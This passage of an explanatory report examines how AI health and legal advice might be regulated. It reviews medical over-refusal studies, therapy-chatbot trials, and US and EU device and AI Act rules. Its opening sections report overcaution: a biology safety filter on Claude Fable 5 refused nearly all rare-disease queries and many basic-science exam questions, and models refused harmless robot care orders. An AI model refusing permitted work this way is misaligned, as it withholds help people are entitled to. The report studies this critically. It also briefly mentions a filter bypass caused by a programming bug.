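Claude Fable 5's broad filter affected medical questions, although Anthropic did not intend it to restrict medical advice. Anthropic feared that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a journalist asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the system switched to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

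*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect that summer. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts and 99.4% of requests to suggest a rare disease from a list of symptoms. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused between 0% and 0.4% on the same tests. Fable 5's refusals did not correspond to how difficult the questions were. Of the 258 exam questions that it refused or got wrong, the other three models all answered 215 correctly.

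The refused exam questions also had little to do with personal advice. About 92% were basic-science questions of the kind students learn before they see patients, compared with 45% of the questions Fable 5 answered. A filter that reacts to biology terms will block a question about receptors and may let through one about whether to stop taking a medicine.

The researchers then reworded the rare-disease requests to simply list a patient's symptoms, instead of telling the model that it was assisting a specialist physician. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 requests that it had refused before. This counts against the second premise as critics usually state it, because an innocent rewording got past the block less than one time in ten. However, this was only one rewording, and the block held because the model refused nearly everything. The evidence suggests that a company can enforce a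 restriction against ordinary rewording if it is willing to lose much of the lawful use. Nobody has yet shown that a company can do so for medical advice without that loss.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish what caused the refusals. They doubted that Anthropic's biology filter was responsible, partly because Anthropic had described a system that passes blocked questions to another model, and no other model answered theirs. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, only Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly, as these researchers did, got a refusal unless they had set up the switch themselves. So the biology filter seems the most likely cause, and most people using the apps would have received an answer from the other, weaker model. A company could not comply with a ban on medical advice by switching models, because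 the weaker model gives advice too.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the filter's categories to describe harmless uses in detail, and had retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related switches by about 85% and that users should see far fewer on questions about symptoms and lab results. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic expects it to keep blocking some harmless questions. A developer can therefore fix much over-refusal within two months, at least when most of the blocked questions are far from the dangerous topics.

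Without a broad filter, assistants now refuse few health questions, as the figures from *HealMed* and similar tests showed, but they can refuse more often when they are instructed to act. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless orders for a robot that looks after patients. The models refused 11.9% of these orders on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

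The evidence on law is thin. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first systematic study of over-refusal in courts and legal work. It tested small models that an office can run on its own computers. In the later version, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, mentioning the supreme court raised the refusal rate of a model called Apertus from 1.1% to 19.3% on French passages but only from 1.4% to 3.9% on English ones. Those refusals came from training unrelated to unauthorized practice. No one has publicly tested a filter built to block legal advice but allow legal information.

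A filter that wrongly blocks an answer can do harm beyond withholding information. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, warns that a badly designed refusal can add to a person's distress or make them less likely to reach care. For example, someone who describes a panic attack and gets a stock refusal may not ask anyone else for help that night.

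### What a law can fairly demand

A legislature could hold a company liable for every forbidden answer that gets through. In the example of a million questions, a filter that is right 95% of the time would let through 2,500 violations. The company would lower the filter's threshold for blocking to reduce them, because nobody can sue over a wrongly blocked question. Anthropic's prototype gives some idea of how many ordinary questions such a filter might block. Its builders prioritized resistance to attack, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

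The alternative is to require reasonable measures and test whether they work. New York's original bill did not define "permit", so it left open which standard applied. A clearer statute would set published targets for both kinds of mistake and say that a company complies if its filter meets them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues took this approach when they improved their filter, setting a limit on wrongly blocked requests and then choosing the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that limit.

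A ceiling on wrongful refusals should apply separately to the kinds of questions a filter is likely to block. If one conversation in twenty is about health, a filter that wrongly blocks 10% of those conversations raises the overall refusal rate by only half a percentage point. A company could truthfully report the smaller figure without disclosing how often it wrongly refuses health questions.

Tests would have to cover long conversations and innocent rewordings as well as known jailbreaks. They would also have to examine the finished product, because a filter can work correctly while the software around it fails. During the trial of Anthropic's prototype, one report seemed to show that the filter had been completely defeated. The researchers traced the result to a programming error that let testers receive up to 128 further tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter had flagged an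 answer.

The duty also has to fall on somebody who can carry it out. New York's original bill placed it on small firms that rent a model. Such a firm can put its own filter on the text, but it usually can't build a probe without access to the model's internals. A reasonable-measures law could require the developer to supply a tested filter and the deployer to keep it switched on.

Under this standard, a patient harmed by one of the 2,500 missed answers might have no claim against a company that met its targets, even though the law is meant to protect such patients. The standard also requires a set of test questions labelled as information or advice, so a regulator would have to make distinctions on which lawyers disagree. Publishing those labelled questions would at least give companies a usable definition of what they may not say, which New York's original bill did not provide.

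## Whether harm comes from the words or from the setting

The third premise of the case for context rules is that harm depends more on the setting than on the words. A filter judges answers by their text, so even one that met a regulator's targets for both kinds of mistake would help only if the text is what makes an answer dangerous.

### One paragraph and four readers

Take a correct paragraph about acetaminophen, the painkiller sold as Tylenol. It gives a child's dose by body weight and the most a child may have in a day, and it warns that too much can damage the liver. The same paragraph appears in four places:

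1. A nursing student reads it in a textbook. Nobody takes any medicine as a result.
2. A pharmacist reads it in a hospital tool while checking a prescription. The pharmacist has the child's weight and a list of the child's other medicines.
3. A parent with a feverish child reads it at two in the morning in a general-purpose assistant. The parent may mistake pounds for kilograms, or forget that the cold syrup at bedtime contained the same drug.
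4. A teenager reads it in a companion app after an evening of talking about not wanting to live. The teenager has no use for the dose, and may be interested only in the warning.

The paragraph is equally true in all four places, and a filter that checks only answers would treat them alike. The places differ in the reader's purpose, the facts the reader has, and whether anyone checks before the reader acts. Blocking the paragraph everywhere might protect the teenager, but the pharmacist would lose a useful reference and the parent might guess.

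This comparison favours the premise because it keeps the words constant. If the parent were instead given a dose ten times too high, the child could die, although the setting is the same. A pharmacist given the same dose would probably notice the mistake. So the words matter a great deal, and the setting affects how much damage they do. If the parent and the teenager are using the same assistant, as they might be, a rule that sorts products by type would not separate them either.

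Readers may also give the same words more weight when they come from a companion. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, argue that critics have treated a model's output as a technical product and paid too little attention to the advisory relationship, in which users feel understood although no adviser is answerable to them. The essay includes no measurements, but its argument fits the American Psychological Association's advice, summarized in *The Parallel Consultation*, that adolescents, socially isolated people and patients with a diagnosis face the greatest risk from these tools.

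### Why good answers did not help the public

The best test of whether good answers lead to good decisions is a randomized study from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name the relevant conditions and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

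One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. A control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Chose the right level of care, tested alone | Named a relevant condition, tested alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant |
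|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

*From Bean and colleagues.*

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

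Information was lost both when participants described symptoms and when they chose among the models' suggestions. Participants often left out symptoms, and in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only partial information. The models then suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be right. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

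The study does not keep the words constant, because the models gave worse answers to people than to complete case descriptions. Some of the failure was clearly in the answers. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The study does show that nobody can infer the effect on users from the quality of answers to well-written questions. Using simulated patients didn't solve this problem. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on the scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

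Most research on advice to patients measures only the words. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of chatbots that inform patients outside clinics, all of which evaluated the accuracy of the answers. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice mostly recorded what people intended to do, not whether they then sought care.

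The premise would be stronger if professionals reliably caught errors that lay people miss. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 736 decisions by 46 physicians who assess skin conditions, without warning them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model improved their accuracy overall but also led some to rely on it when they should not have. Review by a licensed professional is therefore only a partial safeguard, even in that professional's own field.

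### Results from newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they used are now several generations old. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on members of the public using models from late 2026. Newer studies have tested some of the things that went wrong.

AI models' diagnoses may no longer depend much on how a patient speaks. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) varied the patient's manner of speaking across 115,200 calls to models including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and found that it did not change the diagnosis. But no people took part, and a patient who speaks plainly poses a different problem from one who leaves out a symptom.

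Models have made less progress in asking for missing information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on conversations in which patients reveal their symptoms gradually. The models often failed to ask for details they needed, often recommended non-urgent care too early, and tended to downgrade urgent cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) gives a plausible reason why exam scores conceal this weakness: in a test case, a clinician has already selected and arranged the facts.

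Products built for health questions can also give unsafe advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses to emergencies. When a relative or friend in the case played down the symptoms, its recommendations on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

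The 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out. In that reply's tests of the same four cases, six other models underrated between 16.7% and 50.0% of emergencies, depending on the format of the question. This weakens the original number but supports the third premise, since the error rate for the same cases changed with how they were presented.

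A developer can train a model to ask more questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google chatbot that asks for context before it answers. Participants rated it as more helpful than an ordinary chatbot, but their ratings don't prove that they would have made better decisions. Google has also tested a chatbot that takes medical histories with 98 real patients, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one under the safety criteria set in advance, but they corrected or added something in up to six chats. The researchers did not compare these patients with any others, and a parent using a chatbot at home has no physician to make those corrections.

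### Therapy chatbots under supervision

Trials of therapy chatbots have measured effects on people who were actually distressed. The first trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, built at Dartmouth College. The trial enrolled 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). The researchers gave Therabot to 106 of them and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

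After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Some of that improvement may have happened without treatment, but the Therabot group improved significantly more than the waiting-list group. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, or about once for every four people in the Therabot group. Heinz said afterwards that no generative AI agent was ready to operate "fully autonomously" in mental health.

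Three trials published in 2026 used different comparisons:

- Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Anxiety fell 2.17 points further with Kai than with group therapy, on a 21-point scale, and 2.15 points further than on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore did no better against anxiety than waiting, which makes Kai's win over it less impressive. Kai also reduced depression compared with waiting, but it made no difference to post-traumatic stress.
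- McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, gave 540 US adults either an app called Limbic Care or a digital workbook that taught the same course. People opened the app 2.4 times as often, but symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups. Limbic, the company that makes the app, employed several of the researchers.
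- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT and no treatment in 147 adults over three weeks. Both chatbots lowered scores on one of two depression scales by nearly half a standard deviation compared with no treatment. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, and the trial found no significant difference between the two.

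The Limbic trial is some evidence against the third premise. It kept most of the content the same but changed how people received it, which increased their use of the material without improving their results. The comparison between ChatMind and ChatGPT was too small to rule out a real difference, but it weakens the assumption that a product built for therapy helps more than a general-purpose assistant, which several state laws do not cover.

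All of these results come from people whom researchers had screened, and most of the systems had some arrangement for a crisis.

| System | Who could take part | What happened in a crisis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Adults whom researchers had screened for one of three conditions | On-screen crisis button; staff reviewed conversations and could step in | Heinz and colleagues; Dartmouth |
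| Kai | University students in distress | Alerts to a human support team on duty day and night | Reichman University |
| Limbic Care | Adults with symptoms, excluding those who reported a risk of self-harm | Automatic referral to crisis services | McFadyen and colleagues |
| ChatMind | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | Automatic referral to helplines | Kuta and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, in the same trial | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | Only ChatGPT's own safeguards | Kuta and colleagues |

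The details about Kai come from Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips*, which adds that the researchers do not regard AI as a substitute for human treatment.

Ordinary use has no such screening. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) examined the conversations of 766 ChatGPT users, of whom 195 (about a quarter) scored 10 or more on a depression questionnaire. The 766 users came from a paid survey site and may not be typical, but nobody had assessed them before they opened an account. The ChatGPT group in the trial by Kuta and colleagues comes closest to testing such use. The researchers received no reports of harm, but with only 60 people in that group, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as about 5%.

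Human backup is also less reliable than it sounds. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), clinicians tried to contact users of a chatbot called Sona whose questionnaire answers or, in a second phase, conversations suggested suicidal thoughts. They first tried within about 11 minutes on average, but reached only 31% of the flagged users in the first phase and 42% in the second, even though the researchers gave the questionnaire only when clinicians were on duty. This system could fully comply with a law that merely requires human oversight, although the clinicians never reached most of the people flagged as at risk.

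The benefits may also be short-lived. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 18 chatbot trials that found small improvements in depression and anxiety, with no substantial effect after three months. It also cites a simulation in which 34.4% of vulnerable users' interactions with character chatbots left them measurably worse, though this is not an estimate of harm to real people.

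### Content that is dangerous in any setting

When a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves, better supervision or a better-informed reader would hardly excuse the harm. Several lawsuits against chatbot companies allege something like this. The third premise fails for such content because an AI system has no good reason to address it to any user, in any product.

One way to distinguish content that is harmful in itself from ordinary advice is to ask whether improving it would make it more dangerous. More persuasive encouragement to self-harm, or more accurate instructions for it, would be more dangerous, while a more accurate answer about a child's dose would be safer. Advice about doses, eviction notices or panic attacks mostly harms people who rely on it when it is wrong, misapply it, or follow it instead of getting help.

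An output restriction suits content that is harmful in itself. This category is fairly narrow, and blocking it prevents almost no lawful use. Someone training crisis counsellors might want an example of what not to say, but a legislature could write an exception for that use or accept losing it.

Even so, developers have to make the restriction work. In the test of ChatGPT Health, it directed patients with suicidal thoughts to crisis help more often when they described no specific method than when they described one, roughly the reverse of what a clinician would want. Glasner and colleagues cite a test of 29 chatbots in which none handled suicidal thoughts acceptably.

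Some content falls between the two kinds because its harm depends on the reader. A sound plan for losing weight helps many people but can harm someone with anorexia, and a more effective plan would harm that person more. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* urges caution with chatbots for eating disorders, partly because they can reinforce harmful behaviour. A ban on weight-loss plans would also take them from people with diabetes. It would make more sense to require an assistant to change course when the conversation suggests an eating disorder. That rule would govern what the assistant says based on evidence about the reader.

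The distressed teenager needs the same approach. The paragraph about acetaminophen contains no encouragement, so a filter that screens only for encouragement would let it through. A system that assessed the whole evening's conversation could withhold the paragraph and offer help. Sona already uses a language model to check complete transcripts for signs of risk, but only after each conversation ends, which would be too late to withhold the paragraph.

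### What people lose when advice is withheld

A rule that blocks advice does little harm to people who can phone a doctor and more to people who cannot, including many with mental illness. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, told Dartmouth that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive minimally adequate treatment, and that waits for mental health services average over three months. Almost 75% of the people who used Therabot were receiving no other treatment.

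Shortages explain only part of this gap. People with mental illness also report that they see little need for treatment, want to handle their problems alone or feel too busy. Adding therapists would not reach all of them, and some might still talk to a chatbot. Nearly half of people with mental health conditions who use AI turn to it for psychological support, according to research cited by Glasner and colleagues.

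How much these people lose depends on whether the advice would have helped. In several trials, people who used therapy chatbots improved more than people on a waiting list, which is a fair stand-in for having no therapist. A ban would therefore probably deprive many mildly or moderately distressed people of some short-term relief. It might also protect people at risk of suicide, whom the Limbic trial excluded. The trials can't show which effect is larger, because they are too small to measure rare, severe harms and most tested systems with safeguards that consumer products may lack.

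The access argument is weaker for medical advice, at least on the evidence from Bean and colleagues. Their control group had no assigned chatbot and did as well or better, so on average those participants would have lost nothing if the chatbots had been taken away. But these participants had the National Health Service website, the conditions were mostly familiar ones and the models were from 2024. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Brown (2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 recognized all five emergencies among ten simulated cases, while the health service's online symptom checker underrated one. Five emergencies are far too few to rank the tools, and real patients might have left out a symptom.

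There are no comparable trials in law, so nobody knows whether a tenant without a lawyer does better with a chatbot's assessment or a printed guide. The tenant's alternative to a chatbot is seldom a lawyer, so legislators should compare the chatbot with what the tenant would otherwise use.

The same comparison applies to therapy apps. When Ash blocked its users in Illinois, the law did not provide them with therapists. They could still use a general-purpose assistant, but without researchers reading the conversation or a support team on call.

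## Regulating a product by its intended purpose

The fourth premise is that lawmakers can write a good rule about settings. This could be false even if harm depends mostly on the setting. Medical-device law is the best test of the premise, because American and European regulators have long sorted products by their intended purpose.

### When software is a medical device in the United States

US law defines a medical device by its intended use, so software is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The maker of a device may have to register it, notify the FDA before selling it, follow quality rules and report injuries. Because these duties depend on intended use, they can apply to one product and not to another that runs the same code.

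Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list five kinds of software that the Act excludes, among them patient records, hospital administration and some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps someone decide on a diagnosis or treatment. Decision support is exempt only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

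1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

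The third criterion matters most for chatbots. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. It is a device partly because its user is not a health professional. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against some patient software, but that software is still legally a device.

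For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends a plain-language description of how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical validation. A firm that licenses a general-purpose model might find this hard to write, because the model's developer may not have disclosed the training data. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a professional would not have time to review the reasoning.

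The agency rewrote this guidance in January 2026. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the 2022 version added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the agency to make such substantial changes without seeking public comment. The agency issued the new text on January 6 and replaced it on January 29.

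The revision is more lenient towards software that gives a professional a single recommendation. Although such software still fails the third criterion, because the FDA regards a specific directive as more than support, the agency no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program may therefore recommend a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. This leniency may also cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The emergency directives that Weissman and colleagues got from GPT-4 are similarly urgent, so they would probably still count as device output.

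### The wellness exemption

A company that sells to the public can try a different exemption in the Cures Act, for software that is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. *General Wellness* (2026), which the FDA also revised on January 6, adds an enforcement policy under which the agency does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even to find out whether they are devices.

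The claims a company may make depend on small differences in wording. A company may promise that its app helps users manage stress, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. The agency also accepts an intermediate claim, that an app which records sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. The company with the panic-attack app could therefore offer a relaxation coach under federal policy, as long as the app did not treat panic disorder.

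The FDA's test of risk suits physical objects better than advice. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could injure people without specific controls. In one example, the FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate but still treats it as low risk because its maker claims nothing about disease. The test doesn't directly address bad advice, which is the main danger of a wellness chatbot.

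The guidance also looks beyond advertising. A product loses its wellness status if its labelling, interface or functions include diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance or references to specific diseases. But this list appears in a passage about sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, so a chatbot maker could argue that it does not apply to chatbots. The list is also in tension with the agency's approval of apps that mention anxiety or diabetes.

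### Medical purpose in Europe

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, too, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) summarizes the official guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, which a group representing the member states revised in June 2025. Under that guidance, software's status as a device depends on whether it does more with data than store or transmit them, whether the manufacturer intends it to benefit individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose.

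In a 2017 case about a program for checking prescriptions, the EU's Court of Justice held that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to identify unsuitable drugs, interactions or excessive doses. A product sold for checking whether someone with kidney disease may take ibuprofen would closely fit that description.

Rule 11 of the Regulation then sets the risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default, in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From Class IIa upwards, an outside body has to assess the product before the company can sell it.

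Europe has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that a professional can review. A tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors is therefore a medical device in the EU even if it meets all four American criteria. American law takes more account of context here, since it relaxes the rules when the software advises a trained professional rather than the patient.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

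The EU's AI Act adds a second layer of rules based on use. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires some others to be disclosed as AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. General-purpose models have separate rules, mainly about documentation, with more requirements for models that pose systemic risk.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers any system that is a product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. Most medical AI qualifies this way. Article 6(2) covers systems whose use is listed in Annex III, unless they do not materially influence decisions. The list includes systems that assess emergency calls or decide which patients get an ambulance first.

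Annex III also has an entry on the administration of justice. It covers AI used by a court, or on its behalf, to research facts and law and to apply the law to particular facts, and it extends to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Applying the law to particular facts is also the traditional American test for legal advice, but in the AI Act it matters only when the software helps whoever decides the case. An assistant that assesses an eviction notice for a tenant does this too, but it is not high-risk under this entry. The company must tell the tenant that they are dealing with AI, and national law determines who may give legal advice.

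High-risk systems will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for medical devices and other products under Article 6(1). Until then, the main safeguard for medical AI remains the Medical Device Regulation, which has no counterpart for legal advice.

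### One answer in four products

Suppose a user tells a piece of software that they have a cough, a fever and a sharp pain when breathing in. The software replies that pneumonia is the most likely cause and recommends seeing a doctor that day. A company could offer this software in four ways.

| Offered as | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors | Exempt if it meets all four criteria; no enforcement if it fails only because one diagnosis is appropriate | Medical device, Class IIa or higher; high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028 |
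| A symptom checker for patients | Medical device, because the user is not a health professional | Medical device, Class IIa or higher; high-risk from August 2028 |
| A wellness app | Medical device if it still names pneumonia, though the company may hope that nobody checks | Depends on whether the regulator goes by the stated purpose or by what the app does |
| A general-purpose assistant | Probably not a device, because the company claims no medical purpose | Probably not a device; rules on general-purpose models and AI disclosure apply |

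A company can avoid some state laws on AI therapy by changing a product's name, but a test based on purpose is harder to evade. Calling a symptom checker a wellness app should not work under the Cures Act, because naming a likely disease is plainly related to diagnosis. The company would have to stop the app from naming a disease, such as pneumonia, in its answer. The FDA lets a wellness product tell users that seeing a professional may be helpful, but only if the message does not name a disease or describe a reading as abnormal.

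The main weakness of regulating by intended purpose is that a regulator has no medical claim to point to when the product is a general-purpose assistant. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, lets the FDA infer a maker's intent from a product's design and distribution. The agency could try to use this rule against an assistant, but the company would reply that it designed the product to answer questions about everything.

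So a patient can get the same sentence about pneumonia from a product with a device maker's duties or from one with almost none. The company that states a medical purpose has most of the regulatory duties. Khan and Saeed compare two products built on one model. Their patient-facing triage assistant belongs in Class IIb and is high-risk, while a version that drafts letters for clinicians is probably not a device. Regulating those two differently makes sense because they do different work, but the difference is harder to defend when the symptom checker and the general-purpose assistant give the same patient the same advice.

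### Disclaimers and shifting uses

A maker can also claim a medical purpose in one place and deny it in another. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examined an app called Health Tracker: BP Monitor, which had an estimated five million downloads by June 2024. When first opened, the app told users it was no substitute for professional medical advice. It then offered them an "AI Doctor", a GPT-4 chatbot with five characters who introduced themselves as specialists.

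The researchers told one of these characters that they had just taken a long flight and had chest pain, nausea and shortness of breath. It suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. Two physicians judged that advice dangerous because the symptoms could mean a blood clot in the lungs and needed immediate care.

Freyer and colleagues concluded that the app was a medical device because of its claimed purpose, despite its disclaimer. The test therefore gave the right result, but nobody had enforced it. They also listed 16 health products built on language models, 11 of them for lay people. None had approval as a device in the EU or the United States, though a few, such as a tool for writing clinical notes, may not have needed approval. Six of the 16 were in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customized versions of ChatGPT, so it evidently takes little effort to turn a general-purpose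 assistant into a "Doctor GPT".

Users can change a product's purpose too, even when the maker has stated it honestly. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, imagine a language model that a company offers to family doctors for detecting lung cancer in X-rays. One doctor asks it to look for signs of cancer, but another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it responds. The product now serves patients with any lung disease, although the company assessed its risks only for suspected cancer.

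Device law is based on the assumption that a maker can state the intended use first and then work out the risks. Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers of medical language models first identify the likely users, uses and hazards, then decide what the product is for. This could improve the risk assessment of a specialized product, but the list of likely uses for a general-purpose assistant would be almost endless. Users can also sometimes get around a context-based rule by rewording a question, because the new question can take a product outside the purpose for which a regulator approved it.

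### How companies might avoid the AI Act

Lawyers use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A company engages in it by complying with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sorts the ways of doing this under the AI Act into three tiers: a company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, fit within an exemption, or move into a category with lighter duties. The table applies some of the paper's tactics to products that give advice.

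| Tier | Tactic | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Put a person between the model and the user, so that the system seems less autonomous | A nurse clicks "approve" on every answer a symptom checker writes |
| Scope | Keep the AI outside the EU and let a person pass on the result | A call centre abroad reads a model's assessment and gives European callers its own conclusion |
| Exemptions | Present commercial work as research | A firm runs its therapy chatbot as a study with no end date |
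| Categories | Present a high-risk system as a general-purpose one | A medical chatbot relaunches as an assistant for everyday questions, health included |
| Categories | Define the intended use narrowly, so that somebody else takes on the duties | A developer's terms exclude healthcare, while clinics build products on its model |

*Tactics from Yew and colleagues, with invented examples.*

These tactics are mostly hypothetical. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision under the Act, which was still new, and relied largely on precedents from other fields. They acknowledge that courts may reject some of the arguments. The claim that a human reviewer takes a system outside the Act looks especially weak, because Annex III expressly includes software that only assists a judge. If software did not count as AI whenever a person could ignore its advice, much of Annex III would have no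 effect.

Presenting a high-risk system as a general-purpose one is more plausible. Yew and colleagues give the example of education, which Annex III also treats as high-risk. A company that releases a tutoring system has strict duties, but one that releases a general-purpose model and lists schools among its many uses has fewer, even though the model may reach just as many pupils. The same tactic would work for health, and the company need not be acting in bad faith, since an assistant that helps with tax forms and recipes really is general-purpose.

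Developers have a considerable incentive to define a system's purpose narrowly. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. When developers do define the purpose narrowly, the cost may fall on a smaller firm, because under Article 25 whoever gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose becomes responsible as the provider of a high-risk system. The developer must then supply the documents the firm needs. Khan and Saeed warn that if the developer doesn't, the firm may have no contractual means of getting them. They advise buyers to make the documents a condition of purchase.

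Context rules can therefore fail in much the same way as output restrictions, except that the supplier does the rewording. This affects more people, because a company that relabels a product changes the rules for all its users, while a tenant who rephrases a question gets only one answer. However, a regulator can investigate a company far more easily than it can millions of conversations. Officials can read the company's advertisements, app-store listings and instructions to its model, and the company has money to pay a fine. This gives the fourth premise limited support, which is stronger for dedicated products, where the evidence of purpose is usually plain, than for assistants that truly have no single purpose.

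### Two tiers of application

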